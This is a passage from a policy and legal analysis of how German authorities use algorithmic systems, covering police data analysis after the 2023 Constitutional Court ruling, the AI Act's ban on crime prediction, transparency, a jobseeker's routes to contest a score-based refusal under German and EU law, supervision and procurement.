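On 16 February 2023, a month before the Council published its opinion, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the provisions allowing such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2023, press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*). The Court declared Hamburg's provision void and Hesse's incompatible with the constitution, but did not reject automated analysis as such (Bäuerle 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). Hesse could keep using its provision under restrictions until the end of September 2023.

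The Court's reasoning starts from the right to informational self-determination, which gives people a say over how others use their personal data. According to the headnotes of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automated data analysis* (2023), an analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it processes, including people the police do not suspect of anything. This interference is separate from that of collecting the data, because combining records can produce new knowledge about a person.

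How serious the interference is depends especially on the kind and amount of data and on the permitted method, according to the summary of the test in *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities (the Datenschutzkonferenz). Hesse and Hamburg had hardly limited the data or the method, so their laws allowed very serious interference. The police may interfere that seriously only if there is a sufficiently specific danger to especially important interests, such as someone's life or liberty, but both states had set a much lower threshold. A legislature that wants a lower threshold has to restrict the data and the method.

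The complaints also challenged predictive policing, but the Court held that part inadmissible because the police were not yet using the software in that way. It still indicated that an analysis intrudes more seriously on people's rights if a machine assesses how dangerous someone is, and that self-learning systems need special safeguards. The judgment therefore does not permit unlimited data analysis or a general move to forecasts about individuals, but it leaves room for narrower laws on both.

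### The laws that followed

Legislatures quickly used that room. Bäuerle describes a wave of new federal and state laws, and by September 2026 two of them faced constitutional complaints. One complaint concerns the provision that Hesse amended in June 2023. In March 2026 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, submitted an opinion to the Court in that case. The opinion, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), addresses vague rules, the openness of the permitted methods and the difficulty of auditing the system.

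In the other complaint, the civil-rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte challenges Bavaria's VeRA platform, which also runs on Gotham (heise online, *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria*). Moini filed the complaint for eight people in July 2025 (Moini 2025, *Verfassungsbeschwerde*).

The digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org covers the other states under the keyword *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*. Saxony's parliament has passed a much stricter police law. In Berlin, the Greens and the Left have challenged the new police law in the state's constitutional court. North Rhine-Westphalia's data protection commissioner doubts that the state's provision is lawful. In Baden-Württemberg, Green party members voted to end the Palantir contract at once, but the Green-led state government is keeping it. ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder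 im Fokus* (2026) reports that Hesse's licence is due to expire in 2027.

Much of this debate is about Palantir. A European supplier might reduce dependence on an American company, but the constitutional problem would remain. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the interference with fundamental rights begins before anyone runs an analysis, when the police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool. He considers this enough to make the laws unconstitutional, because they set neither time limits nor thresholds for storing the data. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures make so little use of the Court's advice, since choosing fewer databases would directly reduce the interference.

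The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police and criminal investigators. *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (Brüning 2026) criticises the draft rules for investigators because the thresholds are too low and no judge has to approve an analysis. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach 2026) adds that the federal drafts leave protection against discrimination, human control and effective legal remedies unresolved. The 2023 judgment is a limited guide here because a legislature could restrict the data and raise the threshold as the Court required without specifying which error rates the police must measure or for which groups.

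### What the AI Act bans

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling that person or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, provided that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

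The word "solely" keeps the ban narrow. The ban would cover a program that used people's age, address and debts to predict whether they will commit burglary. It generally does not cover forecasts about places or searches for links between a known suspect and other records. COMPAS would be a harder case because it combines personal characteristics with a criminal record. An authority might try to avoid the ban by adding a human assessment to the score, but if automation bias leads the official to merely adopt the score, the assessment would not serve the rule's purpose.

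The Act's duties for high-risk AI may still apply to systems that the ban doesn't cover. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, concludes that police analysis tools regularly count as high-risk.

### Between a ban and perfect prevention

Some critics want to go much further than Article 5. Fair Trials, which campaigns for fair criminal justice, has called for a ban on forecasts about people and places, arguing that they repeat discrimination in police data and undermine the presumption of innocence. A commentary that netzpolitik.org lists under *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* argues that automated surveillance tools have no place in a democracy.

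Police representatives answer that their tools have not kept up as crime has moved into digital data. Peglow, who chairs the detectives' union Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter, complains that colleagues investigating criminal and terrorist networks have to work as they did 20 years ago. Palantir's chief executive credits his software with helping to prevent several major terrorist attacks in Germany, according to a parliamentary question printed by the Bundestag (2026). The union's argument is plausible for searching large amounts of evidence, and the cash-machine case supports it. The executive's claim is weak evidence because he sells the product. Neither argument shows that the police can predict who will commit a crime.

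The Council opposes condemning predictive policing outright. It understands the fear of a surveillance state, but argues that a system's effect on human authorship depends on its design and, above all, on how an organisation uses it in human decisions. Human officers discriminate too, though a fault in software can affect far more people. For programs that search online chats for adults grooming children, the Council accepts an automated hit only as an alarm that human experts must check. It also acknowledges the objection that such programs would monitor private conversations without suspicion.

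The ninth recommendation for public administration in "Mensch und Maschine" covers all authorities responsible for averting danger, including the police. They must weigh risks to privacy and equal treatment against the prospect of considerable improvements in public safety, and society should debate that balance extensively. "Mensch und Maschine" adds that a state bound by the rule of law cannot prevent every breach of the law.

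The reason again concerns authorship. People can obey a law, such as the ban on injuring others, because they see that it is right. The Council argues that if the state made every offence impossible, people would stop seeing themselves as responsible for living together in freedom. This is a good argument against trying to prevent every offence, but a weak one against sending an extra patrol after a burglary, because people can still choose whether to obey the law.

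The balancing test has more practical force, provided authorities take the demand for "considerable improvements" seriously. Burglary forecasts pose a fairly small risk to individuals, but their benefit is unproven, so they justify at most a cheap trial with a proper comparison area. A forecast that someone will commit a crime can expose that person to surveillance or detention for something they have not done. The police should have to show a substantial benefit and acceptable error rates for each affected group before using such forecasts. Few person-based tools could meet that standard today, so the Council's position is closer to the critics' than its rejection of a ban suggests.

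## What must an authority explain, and how can a person contest its decision?

Error rates restrain an authority only if someone can check them. The Council speaks of opacity (Opazität) when people who use a system, supervise it or live with its results cannot tell how it reached those results. It gives three causes. A manufacturer may keep the method secret to protect its intellectual property. The method may be too complex for anyone to trace a particular result. Or the organisation around the software may be so unclear that an outsider cannot find out who relied on a score, at what stage, and whether they were free to ignore it.

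A purchase contract can give auditors access to a secret method, and a simpler model can reduce complexity. Neither measure helps when it is unclear how the authority's staff reach a decision. Publishing a benefits program's source code, for example, would not show whether the caseworker had read the file.

### Why openness does not guarantee control

The Council argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for control and responsibility. This is more cautious than the view of many people, who treat transparency as the foundation of everything else. *Denkimpuls Digitale Ethik* (Balkow and Eckardt 2019), for example, calls it the basis on which humans can check algorithmic systems.

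Transparency is not sufficient because people may fail to act on what they can see. Anyone can follow a decision tree, a series of simple questions leading to a result, but this does not help if nobody takes responsibility for the result. Organisations can also publish irrelevant information, or so much of it that the relevant part is hard to find. The Council calls this strategic transparency and is referring mainly to online platforms.

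Deep-learning systems are neural networks with many layers, and their workings are hard to interpret. The law can still make a manufacturer or user fully responsible for such a system even if they don't know how it processes a case, so transparency is not strictly necessary. They must then justify accepting the opacity, perhaps on the grounds that little can go wrong or that the forecasts are much more accurate.

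The Council thinks greater accuracy may outweigh the lack of an explanation in cancer diagnosis. For sensitive administrative decisions, it says the need for fully comprehensible reasons may mean that authorities must not use opaque systems at all. This is consistent with the rest of its argument, because giving reasons is a different task from keeping control. A patient mainly needs the right diagnosis, and a tissue sample can show whether the software was correct. An authority has power over people who can't take their application elsewhere, so even when a refusal is accurate, it has to give them grounds they can dispute.

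The reach of such a ban depends on what the software contributes to the decision. An official can still decide on the facts and explain the decision fully if an opaque tool only suggests which files to read first, but not if a low score is itself the ground for refusal. The difficult cases are those in which a score sways the official, who then finds acceptable reasons for the same result. Language models make this easier because they can draft a fluent justification for either outcome. The title of Behörden Spiegel's *KI kann Entscheidungen vorbereiten, der Staat muss sie begründen* (2026) is the usual formula that AI can prepare decisions but the state must give reasons for them. This works only if the stated reasons are the ones that led the official to the decision.

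Recommendation 3 holds state bodies to high standards of transparency because fundamental rights bind them. It aims to protect people from discrimination and to enable authorities to give reasons, and these aims require different information. In the Council's example, a woman who wants to know why she did not get a loan needs a different explanation from a supervisory authority checking whether the software systematically disadvantages women. She needs to know which facts about her counted, while the supervisory authority needs error rates for each group.

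Cross-cutting recommendation 10 therefore calls for standards that fit the task, the recipient and the context, with binding technical and organisational rules to implement them. The standards should set how much an organisation discloses and whether it does so before, during or after use, while taking account of data protection, security and trade secrets. The recommendation does not specify who should write the standards, or what happens when a trade secret conflicts with an applicant's need for reasons.

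### How closely must an official look?

Under recommendation 1, the more deeply a decision affects someone's legal position, the more critically officials must question the software's broad categories and the more they must consider the specifics of the case. In 2019, the Data Ethics Commission, which advised Germany's federal government, had already proposed a similar approach, with graded supervision of algorithms. An expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* summarized this as greater disclosure duties for algorithms that intervene more strongly.

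A Swiss system that the Council describes shows one way to match scrutiny to risk. Prison and probation services use a screening tool called FaST to sort offenders by their risk of reoffending. Offenders in category A need no further risk assessment. For those in category B, the caseworker makes a short check using a list of questions and sources such as the criminal record. For those in category C, a psychologist with forensic training examines all the available information.

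This concentrates human work on the people who are likely to face the heaviest restrictions. But the tool's score determines who gets that attention, so nobody reviews the case of a dangerous person whom it wrongly puts in category A. Recommendation 1 needs a criterion that does not depend on the score, such as whether someone could lose their income, home or child because of the decision. The Council does not list such decisions, so ministries would have to, and managers would have to allow more time for the serious cases.

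The AI Act only partly meets this demand. Its duties depend mainly on the kind of system, so the same rules can apply to refusing a small payment and to withdrawing someone's whole income.

### From the refusal to the courtroom

Suppose a 48-year-old warehouse worker asks his employment agency to pay for a course that would qualify him as a bus driver. Software estimates that he would have a low chance of finding work afterwards, the adviser refuses the funding, and nobody tells him about the estimate.

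Book X of the Social Code (SGB X) governs procedure for social benefits. Its section 31a allows a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. This rule is looser than section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not allow discretionary decisions to be fully automated. The agency must still consider relevant facts that the applicant supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. Funding a course involves discretion, so an official will normally have to decide.

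Section 31a does not cover decision support, even if the adviser looks at the file for only a minute. Djeffal's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* placed decision support under the heading "terra incognita", and German procedural law still has few rules made for it.

An authority must generally hear people before it takes away a right they already have, but usually not before it refuses a new application. The worker may therefore have no chance to correct the score before the decision. Under Section 35, the agency must state in its notice the main factual and legal grounds and, for a discretionary decision, the considerations behind it. It may omit reasons from an automatically produced notice if the circumstances do not call for them, but the worker can demand them within a year.

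The agency might write to the jobseeker that the course "would not sufficiently improve your prospects of employment". He could not tell from this reason that a program made the forecast, which of his characteristics lowered it, or how often the program is wrong about people like him.

An applicant who is refused normally has one month to object. The agency must then examine whether the refusal was both lawful and sensible, which is a fuller review than a court would give. The applicant may also inspect the file as far as needed to defend their interests. But the agency can withhold drafts and immediate preparatory work until the procedure ends, and it may try to classify the algorithm's score as such work. It can also withhold material to protect the legitimate interests of others, which a software supplier might invoke. If the score never entered the file, the applicant will not find it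 there. The official who reviews the objection may also see the same score and start from it, as the first official did.

If his objection fails, he has another month to sue in the social court, which charges benefit claimants no court fees. The judges investigate the facts themselves, but they review a discretionary decision only to check whether the agency stayed within its legal limits and used its discretion for the proper purpose. They can't check this reliably if they don't know what influenced the adviser. The agency is allowed to add missing reasons during the case, so it loses little by giving too few at first.

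The Council insists that people affected by these systems have the same rights to an explanation and an objection as anyone else. German law formally gives workers these rights, but in Recommendation 6 the Council also asks that their rights to inspect and object be effective. These rights are not effective if workers don't know there is a score to challenge.

### What the European judgments changed

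Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union have strengthened the position of people contesting decisions under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers solely automated decisions. One concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention* explains that SCHUFA assigns people to groups with similar characteristics and uses this to predict their behaviour. On 7 December 2023 the Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 when a bank employee signs the refusal.

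The ruling fits an authority that obtains scores from an outside body, because SCHUFA calculated the score and someone else made the decision. It fits less well if the authority runs the software itself. In either case, the worker would have to show how heavily his adviser relied on the score. The best evidence would be how often advisers depart from the score, but only the agency has those figures.

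In the other case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation that enabled her to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

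Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain the procedure and principles it applied, but did not have to disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be. If a company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

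This settles much of what cross-cutting recommendation 10 left open about trade secrets. For the warehouse worker, a useful explanation might be that a completed apprenticeship would have moved him into a better group. If he has completed one and the agency failed to record it, he can win on that point. He would still not learn whether the model is any good. This right to an explanation of the logic also depends on Article 22. If the adviser weighed the case properly, the worker can ask for the personal data the agency holds about him, but not an account of how the model works.

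### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act goes further because it also covers systems that merely support an official's decision. If the retraining course counts as an essential public benefit or service, which is not certain, the agency's software would normally be high-risk, with these consequences:

| Article | What the authority must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Tell people that it uses the system to make or support decisions about them; monitor the system and keep its logs | Telling people about the system does not explain the result |
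| 27 | Before first use, assess who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain | The public database contains only a summary |
| 49 | Register its use of the system in an EU database | Entries on policing, migration and border control are not public |
| 86 | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |

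Articles 26 and 86 would close the largest gap in the worker's case. The agency would have to tell him about the software, and he could then ask what part it played in the decision. But Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer, and his one month to object would keep running, so he would have to object first and add his arguments later. The Commission's proposed postponement would also delay the duties in Articles 26 and 27.

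Journalists, researchers and advice centres can use registers to find systems that deserve attention, though few claimants will search one before applying for a benefit. The EU database covers only high-risk systems. The German federal administration also has a catalogue of its AI projects, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, which is partly meant to help authorities reuse one another's software. This catalogue does not replace a legal duty on every federal, state and local authority to list the programs it uses to make or prepare decisions about people. The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms in 2022, which shows that a broader approach is workable.

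### Who supervises the authorities?

Recommendation 6 says that effective objection may require "further" procedures and institutions, but does not describe them. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein already had one possible model, the KI-Rüge. This special complaint, created by the state's IT-Einsatz-Gesetz of 2022, lets people have a human review a decision made with AI. Its advantage is that people can object to the use of the technology without first finding a mistake in the result. It applies only to authorities in that state.

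Cross-cutting recommendation 9 calls for well-equipped institutions to supervise AI in sensitive areas, and the Council wants outsiders to be able to check whether systems meet quality standards. EU member states had to name their supervisory authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025, according to the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 97/26* (2026). The German law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after that deadline. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecommunications, announced its new supervisory role the same day.

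Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the Bundesnetzagentur supervises AI systems used by federal bodies such as the employment agency. For systems used by a municipal youth office or a state police force, the state names the supervisor. An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur handles particularly sensitive fields, including federal law enforcement, migration and justice, but not software for social benefits. The chamber consists of the regulator's president and vice-presidents, takes no instructions and reports to the Bundestag every year.

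People can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur without knowing which authority is responsible. It must forward the complaint to the right authority and tell them which one it is. But a complaint to a supervisor does not replace an objection, and it will not reverse the worker's refusal or extend his deadline.

The rules for federal finance authorities are weaker. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that one of them is breaking the AI Act in tax matters, it may use its enforcement powers only with the Finance Ministry's agreement. If the two do not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case. The ministry responsible for these authorities can therefore end up supervising them, which is hard to reconcile with outside control. Germany now has the supervisory institutions the Council asked for, but their independence is uneven, so recommendation 6 is only partly met.

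### What to ask before buying

Many problems with objections begin when an authority signs a contract for proprietary software. Officials may be unable to inspect the software, for legal as well as technical reasons, and the Council notes that someone could even hide deliberate discrimination in it. It cites a United Nations report's warning of a "digital welfare dystopia", especially where private companies are responsible for a welfare state's software.

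Recommendation 4 therefore calls for binding, public quality criteria on matters such as accuracy, errors and bias. It also calls for documentation of the methods used and a critical review of how authorities buy software. The Council does not specify who should do this work. Ministries or legislators would have to set the criteria, and purchasing offices would have to write them into tenders. The employment agency's tenders, for example, could require error rates for each group of job seekers, measured on German data, and access to the model for auditors and courts. Cross-cutting recommendation 8 suggests that open-source software may be appropriate where people have no choice but to use an invasive system.

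The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document them and state their accuracy, but sets no minimum accuracy for a benefits score. Recommendation 4 is therefore partly met on documentation but largely unmet on binding thresholds. According to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung* (2026), the federal government does not require suppliers to disclose which code AI has written. Such a rule would concern how programmers produce software, not how the software assesses people, so its absence is weak evidence of the government's view of risk scores.

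Under Recommendation 7, which applies before any purchase, politicians, officials and the public should be alert to the dangers of automation and debate whether a given task needs a technical solution at all. In Denmark, this debate came early enough to affect the outcome. The town of Gladsaxe planned to identify children at risk by combining facts about their parents, such as unemployment, mental illness, divorce and missed dental appointments. After pilot trials and considerable protest, the authorities shelved the plan. In Australia, by contrast, the "Robodebt" system was already collecting money when critics showed that it was unlawfully burdening vulnerable people with debts.

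German discussion in 2026 is more often about speed. The Bundestag's *Rolle von Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Verwaltung* (2026) presents AI as a way to make administration more efficient and ease the load on staff. *Was der EU AI Act für die Verwaltung bedeutet* (Faber, 2026) describes local authorities that hope AI will help them cope with a wave of retirements, and warns that the AI Act could severely hold them back. The staff shortage is a serious argument, because a claimant who waits six months for an official also suffers.

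In *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung*, Menhard (2026) asks the kind of question the Council wanted. She attributes slow digitalisation partly to authorities storing knowledge in documents instead of machine-readable data, and criticises the digital ministry for promoting opaque and error-prone AI agents instead of fixing this. If the data were machine-readable, a conventional program could calculate many benefits and show every step.

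No general rule requires an authority to hold that debate before it buys a system. Article 27 of the AI Act requires an assessment of the harm a system might do, but not of whether a simpler method would be enough. A data protection impact assessment comes closer because it must cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, but authorities can usually keep it internal. They could start, at little cost, by publishing the section on necessity and proportionality before signing the contract.
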